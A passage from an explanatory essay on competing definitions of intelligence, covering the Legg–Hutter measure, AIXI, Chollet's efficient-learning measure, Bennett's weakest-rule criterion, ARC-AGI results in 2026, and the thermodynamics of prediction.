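Patel then pointed out that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, and that one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case because it resembles planning with known rules more than learning how the physical world works.

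So Sutton's objection applies to a model that only predicts text, but much less clearly to the systems that developers build from one. It is also hard to reconcile with two of his other statements. Under his 2016 test, a chatbot has a goal for any user who understands it best as trying to answer the question. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he estimated that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". If a system can have that share of intelligence without a goal, having a goal can't be the essence of all intelligence.

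### The Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers a definition that, unlike McCarthy's, produces a number. It starts from the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

They describe an agent and its environment as two systems that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. In their Two Coins game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, its best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, is always to guess one head. If that guess keeps failing, an intelligent agent will conclude that the coins are biased and change its guess.

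Animal trainers use reward because they can't explain a task to a rat, and Legg and Hutter use it for the same reason. They admit that a low score may mean that the animal couldn't solve the task, or only that it took a long time to find out what the task was.

The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set.

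- The set contains all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. They can involve chance, as a coin toss does.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

With the limit on total reward, Legg and Hutter avoid having to choose how much weight to give later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Researchers often settle such comparisons by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But at 5% per turn an agent has little reason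 to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and any fixed rate gives too little weight to distant rewards for some tasks. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition instead of a different one for each discount rate. Under their limit, the timing of rewards is part of each environment's description.

The weights are necessary because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. These weights favour agents that follow Ockham's advice to prefer simple explanations, which Legg and Hutter regard as a large part of what intelligence tests measure. They don't expect following this advice to succeed every time. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note after every "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but on that turn the man shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent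 enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer, which is why they average over environments instead of judging by one result.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine one with an intricate structure in which every agent always gets the maximum reward, even if it does nothing. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's score. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Ockham's razor concerns how simple an explanation of the world is, not how simple the best behaviour is.

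Specialized programs score very low on this measure. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The simple program scores higher because it earns at least some reward in a vast number of environments, including the simplest, while Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in trivial ones.

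### A world with two environments

A toy example shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only two environments. In both, the agent has two turns, and on each turn it can pull a left lever, pull a right lever or wait. In the first environment, each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Waiting never earns a reward. Suppose also that the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

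| Policy | Reward if left pays | Reward if right pays | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left first, then change levers if it didn't pay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Always pull left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Pull a lever at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5, or 0.141, and no other policy does better. Always pulling left comes close because the left-pays environment has four times the weight of the right-pays one. Always pulling right does just as well in the right-pays environment, but that environment is more complex and so has less weight, which is why this policy scores lower than pulling at random.

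Nobody can do this calculation with the real measure, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K. Hutter reports that researchers have used approximations to rank simple systems.

### AIXI's two parts

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so this result isn't independent evidence for the measure or for AIXI. AIXI is still useful here because it separates cleanly into a part that compresses and a part that doesn't.

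On turn k of a life that lasts m turns, AIXI takes the action that maximises

Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum is the *predictor*. It runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs a particular history of observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This is Solomonoff induction, except that the programs take the agent's actions as input. The predictor therefore gives the probability of each observation and reward for each action the agent could take.

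Everything to the left of that sum is the *planner*. The r terms are the rewards from the current turn to the last. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action in response. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next.

In the lever game the predictor starts with weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so it gives the left-pays environment a probability of 0.8 and the right-pays environment 0.2. The planner works backwards from the second turn. If the agent has already pulled a lever, it knows which one pays, so its second turn is worth 0.5. If it has waited, it knows nothing new, and its best second turn is worth only 0.4. The three possible first moves therefore compare as follows:

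- pulling left is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9
- pulling right is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6
- waiting is worth 0 + 0.4 = 0.4

AIXI follows the top policy in the table, which is to pull the left lever first and switch levers if that doesn't pay. A pull may pay now, and it also shows the agent which lever to pull next. The planner takes both benefits into account without a separate rule for exploring.

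Code length measures how well the predictor does. If the agent pulls left and the lever gives a reward, that result takes 0.32 bits to encode, and if it gives none, the result takes 2.32 bits. But code length gives the agent no reason to pull a lever. An agent that cared only about short codes for its own observations would wait on both turns, because it would then know exactly what it was going to see and need no bits to record it.

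Legg and Hutter provide another example, a playground slide. If resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1 on this turn, it gives 0.5 on the next. Climbing gives nothing on this turn, but sliding down gives 8 on the next. Suppose two agents have the same table of what followed past actions. One maximises only the next reward, so it rests. The other maximises the sum of the next two rewards, so it climbs and gets more than five times as much reward over the two turns. Both agents get the same score on any measure of compression, because their predictions are identical.

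Compression can also produce good actions by imitation. A model that has compressed a grandmaster's games will predict the grandmaster's next move, and a very simple program could then play that move. The program needs no planner, because the grandmaster has already done the planning. Sutton doesn't want to call this mimicry intelligence. Imitation works as long as somebody has left records of people pursuing the right goal in similar situations.

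Engineers have built the two parts separately and joined them. Hutter describes MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI that uses a data-compression method as its predictor and a search method from computer Go as its planner. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. In his conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an occasional exception. MC-AIXI-CTW seems to be one, though only for small games. Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed made the narrower claim that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it discovered itself.

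### What reward adds to prediction

If AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor, there is a good case for counting both as intelligence. In some tasks, almost all the difficulty is in the planning. A short program that contains the rules of chess predicts perfectly which position will follow from any legal move, but it has no method for choosing a move. It would be strange to call it intelligent about chess. A defender of the compression view can rightly reply that the program would be poor at predicting the moves in real games, but search would supply much of what it lacks.

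Legg and Hutter argue that prediction has no use without a goal. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

A more serious argument concerns relevance. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised), Boer and Sileno point out that compression alone doesn't determine what counts as signal, or which errors are acceptable. Engineers who design audio and video formats can throw away a great deal of data because they know which details people won't notice. In terms of rewards, losing those details carries no penalty. An agent with limited memory in a complicated world also has to throw most things away, and Boer and Sileno think it can't decide what to keep without some standard from outside the data.

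Suppose a car's camera records a street, and each frame takes 10,000 bits to encode the movement of leaves and 1 bit to encode whether the traffic light is red. Predicting the leaves 1% better saves 100 bits per frame, while predicting the light perfectly saves at most 1. The model that is better at predicting leaves therefore achieves better lossless compression, even though the model that predicts the light is more useful for driving.

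Neither the phrase "predicts later data" nor the information bottleneck resolves this. Both justify discarding details of the past that don't help to predict the future, but the leaves' motion does help, because they will still be moving in the next frame. A bit saved on the leaves counts as much as a bit saved on the light. Only the vague phrase "can guide action" in the compression definition concerns the difference between the leaves and the light.

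Reward determines which details matter, but only for one goal at a time. If the passenger later wants to know how windy it was, a system that kept only the traffic lights can't tell them. The complex environment with constant reward is an extreme case, since an agent there loses no reward by learning nothing about its surroundings, unless the rewards later change. Sutton gives the reason for keeping more in his 2001 essay, where he asks for knowledge that a system can use in several ways, at least partly independently of the use its designers first expected. A system that doesn't know its future goals has to judge the value of information before it knows what the information is for. Code length is a crude way to do that, because it treats all bits alike, but it doesn't tie the system to a single purpose.

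So the relevance objection refutes the claim that lossless compression is the whole of intelligence, but it doesn't show that we should measure what a system knows by the reward it earns.

### The forecaster that never acts

The last row of the lever table describes an agent that always waits and scores zero. This could be a perfect forecaster, which gives the right probabilities for each lever's reward but has no objective. It could also be an agent that understands both environments and is trying to avoid reward, or a stone. All three get the same score because universal intelligence depends only on what a policy does.

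Legg and Hutter notice part of this problem. They call random action the least intelligent policy, except for the policies of agents that are trying to perform badly. But an agent that reliably does badly may need to know as much about its environment as one that does well. A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks competence, or that it is competent and wants something other than the reward. The measure combines an agent's competence with its goals, and we can't recover either from the score alone.

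Their claim that intelligence without an objective is unobservable is also too strong. We can calculate a language model's code length from the probabilities it gives to the next word, whether or not it is pursuing a goal. We can also tell that the correct model of the alternating source is better than the coin-flip model, although neither model acts. Such predictions also have practical consequences. A tide table does not affect the tides, but harbour masters have long relied on tide tables to achieve their own goals.

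A defender of the measure could answer that forecasting is also a task, since a system that announces its forecasts will earn reward in environments that reward correct predictions. Hutter expects AIXI to be an optimal predictor if it is rewarded for predicting correctly, although he says that researchers have so far proved only weak versions of this. The reply works for a system set up to announce its forecasts in the form an environment rewards, but the measure still doesn't count knowledge that a system has and doesn't express.

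In the lever game, the silent forecaster's score rises from 0 to 0.141, the highest possible, if someone adds a few lines of code telling it to take the action with the highest expected total reward. The code contains no information about levers, so it would be odd to say that the person who added it had supplied all the intelligence. Chess is the opposite case, because knowing the rules is easy and choosing well among an enormous number of possible continuations is hard. How much prediction and choice of action each contribute depends on the environment, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

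(There is a further difficulty with the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly, which matters most for claims about generality.)

### Adding benefit to prediction

Chen's definition of intelligence is a compromise between the two views, combining the ability to make predictions with the ability to benefit from them. Chen published it in January 2026 as the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, calling the factor behind the benefit "gainability" and dividing predictions into spontaneous and reactive ones. The hypothesis is meant to explain creativity, learning and planning within one framework and to allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems.

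This view improves on both of the views it combines. Its two ingredients are roughly those of AIXI, so it can explain why a program that knows only the rules of chess plays poorly. It also counts accurate prediction as a separate ability, which the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't do.

But it doesn't fully close the gap, because someone who wants a single score still has to decide how to combine the two abilities. If we multiply them, the forecaster that never acts gets zero again. If we add them, we need an exchange rate between bits of code length and units of benefit, and there is no obvious way to choose one.

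The word "benefit" also reintroduces the objective, because we can't say how well a system benefits from its predictions until we have said what counts as a benefit to it. A forecast of heavy rain benefits both a farmer who wants the crops to grow and a rival who wants them to fail, but they would act on it in opposite ways. Perhaps nothing counts as a benefit to a pure forecaster.

Benefit also depends on resources. Two investors with the same forecast and strategy will make very different profits if one has $1,000 and the other has $1 million. Chen deals with one version of this problem by comparing people with AI agents that can perceive and move as people do, so that lacking a body doesn't count against a machine's intelligence. Differences in money, tools and permission to act raise the same problem. McCarthy's word "computational" would exclude all of these, and the hypothesis needs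 a similar restriction.

Chen's two abilities are probably the right ones to look for, but a combined score would hide the most useful information, which is what each system lacks. A silent forecaster and a chess program with perfect rules but no search could easily get the same score. The forecaster needs a planner and an objective, while the chess program already predicts the board perfectly and needs a better way to choose its moves.

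## The view that intelligence is efficient learning of new tasks

Another rival to the compression view is that intelligence consists of learning new tasks efficiently. Suppose two students who knew no related language get the same mark in the same Danish exam, one after 50 lessons and the other after 500. They now know the same amount of Danish and use it equally well, so neither a measure of stored knowledge nor a measure of success can distinguish them. Most teachers would still say that the student who needed 50 lessons is better at learning languages.

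The AI researcher François Chollet gave the most detailed version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that high skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as the engineers of Deep Blue did for chess, or by supplying enough training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has encountered along with the right response, and in a new situation copy the response from the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve, because that depends only on its fixed rule for measuring similarity.

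His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win.

Chollet therefore separates a learning process from the program it produces. An engineer who writes a program to solve one kind of IQ puzzle has used intelligence, but the program itself is not intelligent. Under the compression definition, a trained network that can no longer learn is intelligent relative to its training data, whereas Chollet attributes intelligence only to the process that trained it.

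To make this precise, he takes the shortest program that performs a task well enough, which we can call the solution, and expresses three quantities as fractions of its length:

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the untrained system already contains.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the system when it arrives, added up over the whole of training.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that someone would still have to describe if they had the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

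Each task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence. Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to the tasks we value more. Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at one task, and that we set this skill to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
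| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because the learner has to receive some of the information more than once. Irrelevant data and lessons on what the system already knows don't count as experience. The system with the solution built in gets zero because it had nothing to learn.

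These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute the formula exactly. Chollet's alternative to the compression view therefore uses the same uncomputable quantity. His definition is also relative, but to a range of tasks rather than a body of data. No learning method beats any other when we average over every possible problem, so he thinks a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. People are specialised too, as they are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

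One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. An elderly judge, for example, might be slow to pick up new skills but understand legal disputes better than any colleague, and it seems wrong to ignore that understanding when assessing intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research on flexible systems, not that it is the one true definition. It is a working definition in Wang's sense, and a good one for that purpose.

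### What the shortest rule throws away

Chollet also argues against the idea that the shortest rule that fits the past is the best guide to the future. Suppose a program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if the number is above 0". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is true, this rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

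Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future works against compressing one's behaviour, because it requires learning more than current tasks need. He points out that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get sweets would be badly educated. Games and apparently useless facts prepare children for situations they haven't met yet.

The example proves that the shortest rule can fail, but it doesn't prove that longer rules usually do better. The nearest-point program puts its boundary at −0.3, halfway between the two stored points. If the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the nearest-point program wrong.

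His argument is also stronger against compressed behaviour than against compressed data. A rule for getting sweets can omit everything that never affected the supply of sweets, whereas a child who had losslessly compressed ten years of observations could go back to all of them when a new question came up. But no brain or typical neural network keeps a complete record of its inputs. A system that keeps only what helped with past predictions may well discard something it will need later.

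### The weakest rule that fits

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2022) proposes a different way to choose between rules that fit the past equally well. He recommends the *weakest* rule, the one compatible with the most possible outcomes. He measures weakness by fixing a finite vocabulary for describing outcomes and counting the descriptions a rule permits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this count is computable.

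The weakest rule and the shortest can differ. A cook is trying to learn what a guest will eat, and has six soups.

| Soup | Temperature | Salt | Bowl | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Hot | Yes | Blue | Eats it |
| Gazpacho | Cold | Yes | White | Refuses it |
| Barley | Hot | No | White | Refuses it |
| Onion | Hot | Yes | White | Hasn't tried it |
| Lentil | Hot | Yes | White | Hasn't tried it |
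| Cucumber | Cold | No | White | Hasn't tried it |

A rule here is a list of conditions that a soup must meet. "In a blue bowl" fits the guest's three responses with a single condition, so it is the shortest rule. "Hot and salted" also fits them. It needs two conditions, but it permits three of the soups while "in a blue bowl" permits one, so it is weaker. No other rule that fits permits more. (Bennett's own counterexample uses abstract symbols, and it overlooks a rule that is as short as the shorter of his two and weaker than both. It therefore doesn't separate the criteria, but the soups do.)

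Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, weaker rules are more likely to carry over from a known task to a larger one that contains it. The proof relies on counting the larger tasks that a rule can handle, a number that doubles with each extra outcome the rule permits. "Hot and salted" permits two of the untried soups and "in a blue bowl" permits none, so "hot and salted" handles four times as many tasks.

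He also tested both criteria on binary addition. There were 16 possible sums, each with four bits of input and four bits of output. A program chose a rule based on some of the sums, and he then tested whether the rule could fill in a missing bit in each of the 16.

| Sums the program saw | Weakest rule gets all 16 right | Shortest rule gets all 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% |
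| 14 | 68% | 24% |

Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each row. With six examples the difference is well within the margin of error, but with 10 or 14 it is too large to be due to chance. He also reports the average share of correct sums that a rule permitted, and with six examples the weakest rules lead on this score by 75% to 48%. This score is less convincing because it favours weak rules by ignoring any incorrect sums that a rule also permitted.

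The experiment is good evidence that the shortest rule isn't always the best choice for small samples. The proof is harder to accept as a general guide, because its result depends largely on how it counts tasks. Suppose instead that a rule must predict exactly which of the three untried soups the guest will eat, and that all eight possible answers are equally likely. Then each rule has a one-in-eight chance of being right, and weakness gives no advantage.

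Most of us prefer "hot and salted" because we know people's tastes rarely depend on crockery. If the guest is a toddler with a favourite blue bowl, though, the shortest rule is probably right. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a similar dependence on background assumptions. Choosing the shortest description agrees with Bayes's rule when the true hypothesis is typical of the prior probabilities and the data are typical of that hypothesis. But if a fair coin happens to land tails every time, choosing the shortest description gives a coin that always lands tails, while Bayes's rule with suitable priors still gives the fair one.

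### How the compression view measures learning

Defenders of the compression view can answer some of this criticism. Description length includes the size of the model, so the program that masters a game by storing every situation achieves little compression. It is therefore not intelligent under either view, though for different reasons.

The same reply works less well against Bennett. He measures description length by counting only the rule, whereas Rissanen also counts the data given the rule. But the rules "in a blue bowl" and "hot and salted" predict the guest's known responses equally well, so counting the data too wouldn't change which description is shorter.

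A better answer is that the ideal compressor, Solomonoff induction, keeps every rule that fits and gives shorter rules more weight. If each condition takes 3 bits to state and we consider only these two rules, "in a blue bowl" gets a weight of 8/9 and "hot and salted" gets 1/9. Once the guest eats the onion soup, all the weight moves to "hot and salted". The early preference for the wrong rule adds 3.2 bits in total to the compressed data. That matters a great deal if the cook gets only one more try, but very little over a year of dinners.

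Compression can also measure learning speed directly. In *prequential* ("predictive sequential") coding, a learner encodes each symbol using only what it has learned from earlier symbols, then updates its model. This is the method described earlier that avoids sending the model's parameters. The total code length is the sum of the learner's losses over all symbols, so it includes the extra bits needed before the learner predicts well.

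The alternating source from earlier, in which each symbol differs from the one before it with probability 0.9, shows the effect. Suppose a fast learner starts as if it had already seen one change and one repeat, and estimates the probability of a change from its running totals. A slow learner does the same, but starts as if it had already seen 100 of each.

| Learner | Bits for 1,000 symbols | Final probability of a change |
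|---|---|---|
| Knows the source from the start | 469 | 0.90 |
| Fast learner | 474 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 581 | 0.83 |
| Never learns | 1,000 | 0.50 |

The fast learner pays only 5 bits for its initial ignorance. The slow learner pays 112, and it still hasn't caught up.

This is a practical way to compare learners that start with the same knowledge, but it differs from Chollet's measure. The system that knows the source from the start has the shortest code in the table, while Chollet would give it no credit because it had nothing to learn. We could penalize built-in knowledge by adding the length of each system's initial program to its total. We could also combine many unfamiliar tasks into one sequence, so that a system could get a short code only by adapting quickly to each. With both changes, the two approaches would reward much the same abilities.

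### Learning from a single puzzle

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for efficient learning. The only prior knowledge they require is the kind he thinks people are born with, about objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry. They don't require language, and the test puzzles are supposed to be new to both the system and its developers.

CompressARC, Liao and Gu's puzzle compressor, is therefore an important case. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with very little experience, in Chollet's sense. It solved 34.75% of the benchmark's easier training puzzles.

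In one of these, the solver has to colour the boxes in a grid according to their position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right, yellow on the left, magenta in the middle and black in the corners. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the dividing lines. After 350, it was giving the side boxes the right colours but was not yet colouring the middle reliably. By the end, almost all the information in the network's input was in four of its 18 components. Liao and Gu found that these four recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to the rule a person would give.

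In some repeats of the experiment, compression also removed the information from one of the four useful components, and the system usually failed to recover the right answer. This is a small example of what Chollet warned about, because the pressure to compress made the system discard information it needed.

The knowledge that people built into the network counts as priors, and it limits what the system can learn. CompressARC can extend a pattern over short distances but not long ones, because of the operations that Liao and Gu built into its layers. They also report that a brute-force search through possible rules, with no training, solved 40% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By Chollet's standard, judging any of these systems requires knowing what it started with as well as its score.

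In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried searching for short programs on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It evolves programs that compress a puzzle's grids, guided by built-in detectors for patterns such as objects. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, about three times CompressARC's rate on ARC-AGI-2, and used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Compressing individual puzzles clearly works to some extent, but it is far behind the best methods.

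### The ARC-AGI series in late 2026

Systems using those methods now score close to the maximum on the first two versions of the test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The separate ARC Prize competition requires open-source systems that run offline. Its winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Four teams passed 85%.

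ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, and there is no bonus for beating the person. The score therefore depends directly on experience, one of the terms in Chollet's formula.

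Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under that set-up and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also found that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

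In 2019 Chollet wrote that deep-learning systems generalised only locally, much like the program that copies the most similar stored case, though he allowed that later methods might do better. His description no longer fits the best systems, which learn new games from very little practice. At least one of them seems to do this by finding short descriptions, as the compression view would predict.

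It is less clear how intelligent these models are by Chollet's formula, because ARC-AGI-3 measures experience within a game but not the priors that a model brings to it. Opus 5 came out after the games' format became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, partly support this. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This evidence covers only one model from July and doesn't show that later gains have the same cause. Still, developers can train a model to be good at a type of game as well as at a particular game.

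### Can compression produce a new concept?

Another objection to the compression view is that some learning requires ideas that aren't in the old data. Records of falling stones and moving planets list positions and times but not forces. According to this objection, Newton added the idea of force, which a shorter restatement of the records could never have contained.

A short description can define terms that never appear in the data. A new term is worth defining if it saves more bits than its definition takes. Suppose someone pulls each of 30 carts with each of 20 springs, always stretched by the same amount, and records the 600 accelerations. If we assign a force to each spring and a mass to each cart, neither of which was recorded, every acceleration is the force divided by the mass, so 50 numbers are enough. At 10 bits per number, the description shrinks from 6,000 bits to 500, plus a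 few bits to state the rule.

The new concepts also improve prediction. If we pull a 31st cart with one of the springs, we can calculate its mass, and from that its acceleration with the other 19 springs. Without the concepts of force and mass, we would have to try all 20.

So new concepts can be part of a compressed description, and the objection fails logically. It is stronger as a claim about discovery, because code length lets us recognise a good concept once somebody has proposed it but doesn't show us how to find one. In theory, a search through all programs would eventually find the concept of force, but no practical system can run that search, and CompressARC can't find a rule that its layers can't express.

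Case and Danger also built a version of AlexNot that rediscovers differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements. This is good evidence that a search for short descriptions can find useful equations without a person proposing them. Rediscovery is easier than discovery, though, because researchers who know the answer also know which mathematical operations the search will need.

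ARC Prize now makes a similar distinction. Faisal reports that its organisers regard the AI proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as evidence that AI can work through open problems once people have formalised them. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply existing ones.

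## What makes a physical system an agent

An agent, as defined here, is a physical system that processes present data to pursue an objective. The table shows how each part of this definition applies to a rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a chess program in the middle of a game, and a language model's weights stored on a disk.

| | Physical system | Present data | Processing | Objective |
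|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | The slope under it, loosely speaking | None | None |
| Thermostat | Yes | Room temperature | Compares it with the setting | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Sugar concentration | Compares it with a few seconds ago | Probably |
| Chess program | Yes, while it runs | The position | Searches through possible moves | Probably |
| Stored weights | Yes | None | None | None |

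The term "physical system" excludes almost nothing except abstractions, such as a chess strategy that nobody is playing. A file of model weights doesn't meet the requirement of responding to present data, because it stays the same whatever happens around the disk. It may hold an excellent compression of past text, but it does nothing until a computer loads it and gives it input.

The rock doesn't meet the processing requirement, though this depends on what we mean by processing. Its path depends at every moment on the slope beneath it, so in a loose sense it turns inputs into outputs. But the slope and gravity also drive its motion. In a thermostat, the input and the energy have separate sources, because a tiny change in a sensor switches on a heater that is powered from elsewhere. A bacterium burns its own fuel to swim, and the sugar it senses affects only how long it swims in one direction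 before turning.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan, Chai and Railton (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the world, directing resources at goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They mention motion-sensitive light switches, which respond to a stimulus in a fixed way and which nobody credits with much agency. A sponge larva scores low because it can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room also scores low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, whereas a grain of sand that happens to follow the same path as the larva in the current is not one.

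Treating agency as a matter of degree is more realistic than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. But goal-directedness is itself one of the seven dimensions, so the scheme shows how goals relate to an agent's other capacities but doesn't give a test for when a system has a goal. The light switch, for example, is a physical system that processes present data, but is it trying to light the room for people? Nearly all the hard cases depend on a similar question about whether the system has a goal.

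### What "physical" adds

Although the word "physical" barely separates the five cases, it brings in thermodynamics, which makes useless memory cost energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a small system, such as a molecule in a cell, whose state responds to a changing signal. At each step the signal changes first, which does work on the system, and the system then adjusts. Its *memory* is the number of bits that its state carries about the current value of the signal. Its *predictive power* is the number of bits that the same state carries about the next value. They proved that, on average, when the signal changes,

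dissipated work = k_B T ln 2 × (memory − predictive power)

Dissipated work is energy that nobody can recover, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, k_B T ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The relation holds because a suitable machine could turn a correlation between a system and its surroundings into work. When the signal changes, the part of the correlation that doesn't help predict the new value is lost, along with the work it could have provided.

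The alternating source from earlier, in which each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.9, makes a convenient signal.

| Signal and memory | Memory (bits) | Predictive power (bits) | Energy lost per change (10⁻²¹ J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating source, perfect memory | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| Alternating source, memory wrong 11% of the time | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin, perfect memory | 1.00 | 0 | 2.9 |
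| Either signal, no memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result needs several conditions:

- The surroundings stay at a constant temperature, and the system starts in equilibrium with them.
- The system's next state depends only on its present state and the present signal, apart from chance.
- The system has no effect on the signal.

The sum of these losses over a whole run is only a lower bound on the total energy dissipated, because the system can dissipate more while it adjusts. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the bound assumes the system's free energy falls during the adjustment.

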